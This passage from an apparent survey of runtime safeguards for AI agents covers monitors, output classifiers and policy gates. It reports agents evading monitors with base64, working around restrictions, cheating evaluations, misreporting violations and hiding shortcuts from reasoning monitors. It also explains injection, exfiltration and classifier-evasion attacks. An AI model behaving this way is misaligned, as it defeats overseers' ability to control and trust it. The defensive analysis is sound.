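| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% and 95% |

The approver in this test was part of the benchmark and applied each task's permission rule, so the results are better than a hurried person might achieve. Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a language model as the approver on logged requests. It blocked legitimate work when they told it to deny unclear cases. Letting it refer those cases to a person preserved nearly all the benefit, and it referred about a quarter of the requests.

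Stopping the violation also prevented most of the false reports about it. For three of the agents combined, the share of runs with both a violation and a false report about it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

### The price of each monitor

Since the two monitors were about equally accurate just before a call, the time and compute they use matter more. The monitoring model read about 4,000 tokens per action and took about 33 seconds per call. The agents' own turns took 5.8 seconds for gpt-oss, 8.8 for Gemma-4 and 30 for Qwen3.8. Scoring an action with the readout took 32 to 97 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent running the text through the agent's model again to get the activations. Calculating the score itself took less than 20 microseconds.

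If an agent made 100 tool calls and waited for a verdict on each, the monitoring model would add 55 minutes to the run, and the readout would add less than ten seconds.

The monitoring model used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn when the agent was Muse or Qwen3.8, which are dense models and use nearly all their parameters for every token. It used 41 to 64 times as much when the agent was Gemma-4 or gpt-oss, which are mixture-of-experts models and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. These figures already assume that the monitor stores its work on earlier text instead of repeating it.

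The ratios are high partly because the monitor, with 27 billion parameters, was large compared with the number of parameters these agents use per token. A smaller monitor or a larger agent would reduce them. A company that rents its model usually can't use the readout or other probes, so it has to rely on the text of the reasoning, if the provider shows it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

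A developer can avoid the wait by letting the agent carry on and reviewing the record afterwards. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its staff use, and reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of that traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups that it had not yet connected to the monitoring system.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had read and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

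The monitor caught agents disguising commands in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, to get past other monitors. It also caught agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an agent received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times and began to answer with instructions of its own, including a command to delete the folder that holds login keys. OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming. It described its models as too eager to work around restrictions to finish the user's task, a behavior similar to the overeager actions that Qu and colleagues studied.

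These catches do not show how much the monitor misses. It flagged everything that employees had reported themselves, and more, but employees notice only some of what their agents do. Davies and Bearman add that deliberate attempts to defeat monitoring systems have exposed weaknesses in coverage. A model may also be too lenient when it monitors a copy of itself, so OpenAI runs several monitors over each record, including older models, though it still relies mainly on its strongest.

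A review within 30 minutes cannot prevent the first harmful step, since a delete command finishes in under a second. It can stop the agent from repeating that step in the next project and give staff time to change a leaked password before anyone uses it. The amount of harm it prevents depends on how much would have followed the first step.

Review after the fact works best for harm that builds up over many steps. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught this, but the monitor was not running.

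### Harm the agent does not recognize

When Wang and colleagues recreated reported accidents, the agents generally did not mention the hazard before acting. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of a knowing violation will miss such cases.

Fayyazi and colleagues prove a related limit for their paired tasks. No monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning or activations can do better than guessing until the agent reads the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. Before then, everything the agent has read is the same in both versions of the task, so its reasoning and activations follow the same distribution. If a coding agent never checks who uses a branch, for example, a more sensitive monitor of its reasoning cannot reveal who does. In the experiments, detection before the agent read the deciding fact scored between 0.48 and 0.51.

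Another check would have to look up the missing fact before the action runs. In a test with gpt-oss, combining a detector with a step that fetched the deciding fact reduced violations from 13.7% to 4.2%, but also lowered task success by 4.6 percentage points.

In the researchers' tests on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline customers, most violations came from ignorance. gpt-oss had never looked up the booking in two-thirds of the cancellations it made against the airline's policy. The readout flagged only 1.7% of the turns with a tool call and did not reduce violations. The agent broke the policy in about 14% of runs without the gate and 15% with it. When the researchers showed agents the correct decision in advance, the agents went against it once in 95 cases. For this kind of error, giving the agent the relevant rule at the right moment prevented far more violations than monitoring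 its reasoning.

A monitoring model has an advantage here because it can use its own judgment. It might flag a plan to delete branches without checking who uses them, even if the agent has not identified a problem. But it could make that judgment from the action and its context, without reading the agent's reasoning.

Prompt injection can also leave the agent unaware that anything is wrong. AgentDojo's standard attack signs the injected instruction with the user's name, and the agents treated it as a real request. When Fayyazi and colleagues set their readout to flag 10% of harmless calls, it flagged only 7% of the injected calls made by gpt-oss and 9% of those made by Gemma-4, which is no better than flagging calls at random.

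After retraining on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the readout flagged almost nine in ten injected calls. On 68 other tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, without reducing task success when there was no attack. A developer can therefore adapt a readout to a new kind of harm, but needs labeled examples of that harm first.

### Reasoning that the agent does not write down

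A model's reasoning can also leave out something that affected its decision. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

Training can make such omissions more common. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating and only stop writing about it. OpenAI researchers tested this in a 2025 paper, *CoT Monitoring*, by including a reasoning monitor's verdict in an agent's training reward. A little of this training improved behavior, but too much produced agents that hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning and accept the drawbacks, which it calls a "monitorability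 tax".

Google accidentally did something similar when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

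A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

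Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives some of the report's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with that ability might settle on a short harmful plan without writing any of it down.

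AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide things unprompted.

OpenAI acknowledges the trend. Davies and Bearman quote its description of "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Google also considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still finds the new model's reasoning legible and informative.

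Internal readouts do not depend on the agent writing honestly, but they may not solve this problem. The readout in *The Agent Knew* was accurate only after the agent had written out its plan. The paper tested neither agents that plan silently nor agents trained to evade the readout, and it cites other work in which models learned to evade monitors of this kind.

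## Checking what the agent says

The last check can go between the agent's final reply and the person who reads it. A filter here can do little about actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a branch. It is much more useful when the text itself would cause the harm, as with another customer's phone number or instructions for making a weapon, because blocking the reply then prevents the damage. Harmful content can also be easier to detect in the reply than in the request, because an attacker can heavily disguise the request but needs a readable answer.

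### Blocking, cutting off and redacting

The simplest filter runs a classifier on the finished reply, then either releases the reply or replaces it with a refusal. The classifier can judge the whole text, but the user sees nothing until both the model and the classifier have finished. Chat products usually stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. A streaming classifier scores the text as it appears and cuts the reply off if the score passes a threshold. This removes most of the wait, but the user has already seen everything before the cut.

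Redaction removes part of a reply and keeps the rest. A program searches for strings with a recognizable form, such as payment card numbers or access keys with a known prefix, and replaces each one with a placeholder. Names and home addresses have no fixed form, so finding them takes a language model. Searching for patterns takes almost no compute, but it fails if an attacker gets the agent to write a key with a dash after every character. It also doesn't account for who may read the data, so it can wrongly redact a user's own phone number when they ask for it.

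A filter that checks only the final reply misses text the agent sends elsewhere. If an agent writes a phishing email and sends it with a tool call, the email never appears in the reply. A developer can run the same filter on the contents of tool calls. If the harness waits for the result before running each call, the filter becomes an action gate.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has described in detail a streaming filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply as it streamed. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content (the "constitution"). According to Anthropic, the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless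 requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. Attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. They also had the model answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that was given only the reply. Such tricks make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

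The researchers' remedy was a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. People paid to break the system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the new classifier used 50% more computing, so the researchers split the work into stages:

1. A probe scores the activations of the Claude model at every token while it writes the reply.
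2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high.

A flag from the probe only triggers a second check, so the developers can set the probe's threshold low. They need the second check because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

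A probe that checks text as it streams is trained on exchanges that each have a single label, but a harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences. If every token in that answer counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score *s* over the last 16 tokens, *z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. They then weight the training error at each token in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore concentrates on the passages that the probe already scores highly in harmful examples, and heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless ones.

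The researchers ran the full system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. Some of those flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse.

The staged system needed 3.5% of the computing that the older two-classifier design used in the same comparison. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the staged system would add less than 1%.

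Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempted attacks and found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No method got it to answer all eight. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about four serious weaknesses. The result is encouraging, but with counts this small, luck could explain part of the difference.

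In a separate test on stored attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. When a reply is streamed, a flag raised just before the last step of a recipe still leaves the user with most of the recipe.

### AgentDoG 1.5

A filter trained on weapons questions cannot judge whether an agent should have made a payment. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a broader check built by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A program between the agent and the user's screen records the agent's tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning. Once the agent drafts a reply, the program holds it and gives the whole record to a small language model. The model writes a short analysis and then a verdict, and the program delivers or blocks the reply.

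The laboratory tested this on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, with GLM-5.1 as its model. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG with Llama Guard 3, an older 8-billion-parameter filter model from Meta.

| Test | What makes a reply harmful | Harmful replies, no check | With AgentDoG 1.5 | With Llama Guard 3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ClawSafety | It reports that a harmful payment is complete | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
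| AgentHazard (one category) | It leaks hidden prompts or other internal instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench (selected cases) | It reveals private or dangerous text | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

AgentDoG missed 64% of the harmful replies in the largest test, a high rate for a check that had access to the complete record. Llama Guard caught none of those replies, but it did about as well as AgentDoG on the two smaller tests.

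AgentDoG takes between 8 and 10.5 seconds to give a full verdict, because it first writes an analysis of roughly 380 to 490 tokens at a reported speed of about 0.02 seconds per token. The paper emphasizes that the first token arrives in under 0.3 seconds on average, but the user has to wait for the verdict. Llama Guard, which writes only a few tokens, needs about a tenth of a second.

The OpenClaw test has no figure for harmless replies blocked, but the rate can be estimated from ATBench, the laboratory's set of 1,000 agent records, about half of them unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter model caught 80% of the unsafe records, and 69% of its alarms were correct, so it raised false alarms on about 35% of the safe records. Many of those safe records were hard cases in which the agent met an attack and handled it properly, so the rate should be lower in everyday use. Still, a false alarm at this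 stage is a serious inconvenience for the user, since it withholds the result of a task the agent has already finished.

### One check at the end or one for every call

*AgentDoG 1.5* gives two reasons for waiting until just before the reply to run a check. Long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the delay from checking each one would add up. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let developers attach a check, but the common ones all allow one just before the reply. The paper adds that a check on a single call can miss dangers that become visible only over several steps.

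The concern about delay is valid for a model this slow. It takes nine seconds to reach each verdict, so checking 100 calls would add 15 minutes to a task, while checking only the reply would add nine seconds. Whether it makes sense to check only the reply depends on where the harm happens.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent about a late parcel. The agent makes 40 calls to search orders and messages, none of which changes anything, but its draft reply mistakenly includes another customer's phone number. The check finds in the record that the number came from someone else's file and blocks the draft, which prevents all of the harm. Checking each of the 40 calls instead would have taken 40 verdicts and could not have prevented more.

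In the branch cleanup example, a perfect judge would detect from the record that the agent never checked whether colleagues were using the old branches. But the judge would finish about nine seconds after the draft, when the branches are already deleted, and blocking the reply would not restore them. Blocking may make matters worse, because the user does not learn that someone should look for a copy. At this point the check is useful only if it sends an alert describing what the agent did.

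A payment works the same way. The ClawSafety test counts a case as harmful when the reply announces a completed payment, so blocking the announcement counts as a success, even though it would not recover real money the agent had already sent. The laboratory chose its other test cases so that blocking the reply could prevent the harm. It kept only 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of that benchmark's attacks do their damage through earlier actions. These choices suit a test of a reply filter, but they leave out most of what makes agents more dangerous than chatbots.

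The argument about delay also covers only two extremes. A harness could run the same judge on the record so far, but only before the few calls that delete, pay or send something. If these were five calls in a hundred, the checks would add about 45 seconds. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that its check cannot prevent harm from earlier actions, and it recommends adding selective checks on tool calls, with human approval for the riskiest ones. Adding these checks may take extra work in some frameworks, but Claude Code already has a hook that runs before each call.

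### Replies that act when displayed

Displaying an agent's reply can also cause an action. Many chat applications automatically fetch the picture when a reply contains an image link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web address sends that address to the site, which commonly logs it. An attacker can therefore send an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to write an image link to the attacker's site, with private data in the address. When the application displays the reply, it requests the image and sends the data to the attacker. Willison, a software developer who collects such cases on his weblog, calls this Markdown exfiltration, after the text format that many chatbots use for links and images.

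A content filter may pass the agent's reply because the user is entitled to read their own email. The data leaks when the application fetches an image in the reply, and an action gate can't stop this because the agent has made no tool call. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email could get past Copilot's injection classifier and leak data through an image that loaded without a click.

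A safeguard that detects dangerous output can still fail if it runs too late. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another flaw in Copilot, which the security company Varonis found and Microsoft has since fixed. Copilot had a safeguard that turned dangerous formatting into plain text, but it ran only after the reply was complete. The user's browser displayed the reply as it streamed and requested the image before the safeguard started. Taler recommends cleaning the text as it is displayed.

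Removing images closes only one route for leaking data. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click, found at the network security company Cato Networks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that they sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file and code. Microsoft fixed all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them. Messaging applications add another route. The security company PromptArmor points out that Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an agent that replies there can leak data as soon as its message appears.

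Developers have responded by restricting what the application may fetch. Checkmarx, another security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not display images from external addresses. That rule stops the leak without requiring any judgment about the text, but it also blocks legitimate images. Microsoft (2025) lists fixed blocks on known leak methods among its own defenses, but the attacks of 2026 show how much these blocks depend on the method already being known. OpenAI uses a more selective check, Safe Url, which is in effect an action gate on the display. It is meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. The application then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

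Such a gate has to cover every feature that can contact the outside world. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests to reduce leaks from prompt injection. The security company Check Point found that web page previews inside ChatGPT could open pop-up windows that weren't subject to those limits, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). In the desktop application, chat data could leak this way without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

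## Fixed rules applied to each tool call

The simplest action gate is an ordinary program that checks each tool call against a written policy. No model takes part in the decision, so an attacker cannot use persuasive text to get a forbidden call approved.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one such gate, the Open Agent Passport. The operator of an agent lists the tools it may use and sets limits on each. In plain words, a short payment policy might be:

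```
transfer_funds: allow only if
    recipient is Acme Paper, City Power or North Rentals
    amount is at most 500 dollars
any other tool: deny
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. The first is from Acme Paper, so the model issues the call `transfer_funds(recipient="Acme Paper", amount=240)`. The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate. The tool is in the policy, the recipient is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the gate allows the call and the harness makes the payment.

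The second invoice is forged, but the model treats it as genuine and calls `transfer_funds(recipient="Quick Supplies", amount=240)`. The gate denies the call because that recipient is not on the list. The harness returns the denial to the model as a tool result with a reason code and a short explanation, which the model can pass on to the user.

A list of permitted values like this one is called an allowlist. The Open Agent Passport also denies any call that no policy covers. If the gate is unavailable, the Passport denies every call unless the operator has chosen otherwise.

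These decisions are fast. Over 1,000 requests, the gate's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. About 15 of those milliseconds went on applying the policy, and the rest on looking up the agent's permissions, signing a record of the decision and handling the request. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it ran a separate Python process. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 12.4 milliseconds for a prototype gate on cloud infrastructure. At 53 milliseconds each, checking 100 tool calls would add about five seconds in total, compared with 55 minutes for the monitoring model that Fayyazi and colleagues tested.

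*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested the gate on 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to break its policy. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the gate, replayed the contestants' messages on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Where the policy listed permitted recipients, the models paid someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs without the gate and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The gate still allowed many payments, and 25,370 of the runs with the gate included a successful one.

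Attackers caused 112 of the 140 forbidden payments by pasting in a fake tool result that showed the recipient as verified. This fooled seven of the models but had no effect on the gate, which compares the recipient with the list and ignores the conversation. The test included no harmless requests, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

### Rules written for one task

A single allowlist has to suit every task an agent might do. If some tasks involve emailing new people, the list has to permit those emails even during a task that only requires reading. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the calls that match. The gate blocks any call that matches no rule.

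A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, `alice`, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow posts only to that recipient.

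One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The agent obeys and calls the email tool, but no rule allows that tool, so the gate blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to `alice`, which the Slack rule allows.

The injected text might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore runs every proposed change through a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of rules permits anything that another does not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that adds permissions needs approval, either from a person or from an automatic setting the developer has chosen. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

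*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a version of Progent in which only two model prompts guarded policy changes, and warns that a hostile tool result could loosen the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the risk returns if a developer automatically approves every expansion.

### Rules compiled from a company's policy

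Progent has trouble when the request leaves out a detail the policy needs. "Pay the bill, like last month" does not name an account, so a policy derived from those words cannot specify the recipient. A policy written by the bank could limit who gets paid, for example to people the customer has named or paid before.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns such documents into gates. Its rules can refer to what has happened earlier in the session as well as to the arguments of the call. For a simulated bank, it produced three rules:

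- The agent may send or schedule money only to a recipient whom the user named or who appears in the account's transaction history.
- The agent may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- The agent may not make a change that nothing in the user's own messages asks for.

The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores that statement.

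In one test, the user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. The file contained an injected instruction to send money to an attacker's account, and the agent tried to transfer $50 there with the subject "Spotify Premium". The gate blocked the transfer because the user had never named that account and it was not in the transaction history. But the same rule also blocks payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only in the bill.

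A language model compiles the policy into rules before the agent starts work, and it makes mistakes. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Ordinary code catches such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. This code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

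On τ²-bench, the airline gate cut the share of data-changing calls that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail gate cut it from 30.8% to 6.9%. A written rule applies whether or not the agent knows about it, so it can stop violations the agent commits out of ignorance. Fayyazi and colleagues' readout missed such violations on the same benchmark.

### NOMOS against other defenses on AgentDojo

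Yu and colleagues compared their gate with Progent and with three defenses that come with AgentDojo. They tested all five on the banking tasks, with the same small open model, Gemma-4-26B, as the agent. The AgentDojo defenses are spotlighting, repeating the user's request to the model, and tool filtering, which at the start of each task picks the tools the agent may use. Each row covers 288 runs with an attack and 48 without.

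| Defense | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack | Change from no defense, in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% | – |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% | −2.1 |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% | +4.2 |
| Tool filtering | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% | −20.8 |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% | −16.7 |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% | −8.3 |

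The two defenses that only change the model's prompt add little overhead, but about a third of attacks still succeeded against them. Tool filtering stopped most attacks but also removed tools that the user's task needed. NOMOS stopped every attack by AgentDojo's measure. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 runs, and the gate blocked it every time. Most of Progent's failures came from requests like "pay the bill, like last month".

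NOMOS's effect on task success is less certain than its benefit. The test used only 16 different banking tasks, so the true change in task success could be anywhere from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of 2. AgentDojo has no written bank policy, so the researchers wrote one, and a real bank's policy might fit the tasks less well.

The results on AgentDojo's other settings vary far more. With the gate, task success without an attack fell from 75% to 70% on travel tasks, from 87.5% to 65% on office tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% on Slack tasks. The attack success rate was zero on office and Slack tasks and 3.6% on travel tasks, mostly because of one attack that needs no tool call. Task success fell so sharply on Slack because the main rule permits only targets the user has named. People often ask an agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to fetch a link it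 found by reading, and the gate cannot distinguish that link from an injected one.

### Tracking where data came from

None of these rules tracks data from the file where the agent found it to the message the agent puts it in. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injection can still leak private data in a plausible email. Data-flow tracking records the origin of every value and limits where it may go.

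The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which a team including two of AgentDojo's creators published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the original system works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads outside text and extracts values such as names or addresses, but cannot give the first model instructions. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.

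Suppose a user asks the agent to send the salary report to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The first model might write this plan:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
report  = read_file("salary report")
send_email(to=address, body=report)
```

An attacker has edited the notes to give `eve@evil.com` as Bob's address. The attacker cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the program without reading the notes. But the second model extracts the wrong address, so the program reaches the `send_email` call with Eve as the recipient. The interpreter then runs the policy for that tool, which allows the email only if the recipient may read the report. Bob may read it but Eve may not, so the policy denies the call.

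An allowlist of email addresses could stop Eve too, but once Bob was on the list, the agent could send him any file. The NOMOS rule that permits only targets the user has named would refuse even Bob's real address, since the user never typed it. The labels let a data-flow policy allow the agent to send Bob this report but not other files.

The drawback is that the first model must plan before it has read anything. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL, Progent and tool filtering on several benchmarks, including AgentDyn, where plans must change midway through a task, and DTap, which has 14 realistic domains and attacks devised by another AI agent. Each table cell shows the attack success rate, then the task success rate without an attack.

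| Defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 62.5%, 86.0% | 53.7%, 68.3% | 38.7%, 80.7% |
| Tool filtering | 3.4%, 34.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 11.2%, 29.0% |
| Progent | 7.1%, 80.9% | 2.2%, 6.7% | 31.1%, 77.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2%, 42.5% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 28.4%, 68.7% |

On AgentDyn, all three blocked nearly every attack but also nearly every task. On DTap, CaMeL and Progent allowed most tasks but also most attacks. Results from AgentDojo alone would have suggested that Progent had largely solved the problem. CaMeL's AgentDojo result depends heavily on the model. The CaMeL paper reports 77% task success with the system and 84% without it in the main test, but the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across the models tested.

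### Attackers who know the rules

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews defenses that sit outside the model. It warns that gates and data-flow systems have been tested much less against adaptive attacks than detectors of injected text have.

In June 2026, they reported a small test of their own on one defense, Progent. It used a weak agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Their injection presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorized, in the hope that the model that manages Progent's policy would add a rule allowing it. The attack success rate was 25.8% with no defense, 4.2% for a standard attack on Progent and 2.6% for the new attack.

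This is weak evidence that such gates resist attacks. As Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack itself may have been poor. They did not try attacks that use only permitted tools, or automated searches for better wording. In this setup, Progent also reduced task success under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

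Their review finds that most of these systems control actions better than they protect confidential data. Progent checks the tool and its arguments but does not record where the data in those arguments came from. An agent could read a diagnosis in a medical file, rephrase it and put it in the title of a calendar invitation. The rules would allow this if the tool and the guest were both permitted. A gate that receives only tool calls and results cannot track data through the model's reasoning.

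CaMeL uses labels to track data, but the CaMeL paper demonstrates ways to bypass them. In one, the attacker makes the program fail with an error only if a private file contains a certain fact. An outsider who can see whether the next step ran then learns whether the file contains that fact, even though no labeled value reached them. The labels also work only if they are assigned correctly. These systems trust whatever the user types, so they also trust a stranger's text if the user pastes it in.

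### Permitted calls that do harm

An agent can still do damage when a rule is correct and the gate applies it perfectly. In *APort Vault*, all 25,370 runs with a payment behind the gate began with an attacker's message. The money went to approved recipients, but Uchibeke notes that this does not show whether the person asking had any right to the payment.

NOMOS had the same weakness in its best test. One injection told the agent to send the attacker a transaction that included the account number of someone the user had recently had pizza with. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent instead paid a known contact, usually that person. The gate let these payments through because the rules allow payments to anyone in the transaction history. AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker got nothing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, such payments totaled $41,250 over 11 runs.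 Of that, $40,000 left the account in four installments during a task where the user had only asked a question.

Harm can also build up over many calls that are each acceptable. Du and colleagues point out that an injected log entry might make an agent restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it. A limit on each transfer does not stop an agent from making a hundred small ones, and Uchibeke lists this as a gap in the first version of the Open Agent Passport.

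One remedy is to write rules about the history of the session. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used a logic that can express conditions such as "no deletion without an earlier approval" or "at most three of these actions in six hours". Run over recorded sessions, their five general rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks built from individually harmless steps and 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, and 79% of the harmless sessions on banking tasks.

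The false alarms came from missing data, not from the rules' logic. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so a rule that required one flagged every payment and deletion. An operator whose system logs approvals should get better results from the same rules.

If a rule relies on history, an attacker can try to forge that history. For example, a simple check might accept a payee whose account number appeared earlier in the session. Kekatos and colleagues found that by planting one line of text, an attacker could get past such a check in 94% to 99% of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only account numbers that came from the proper lookup blocked this bypass without adding false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe a similar danger that AgentDojo cannot test, in which an attacker sends the user a small payment and so becomes a known contact in the transaction history.

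### Policies that nobody wrote

Every gate of this kind relies on a person or model to anticipate the harm. Progent and the Open Agent Passport block any call that no rule covers, so a missing rule stops legitimate work, while NOMOS allows such calls and can let harm through unnoticed. NOMOS's compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy.

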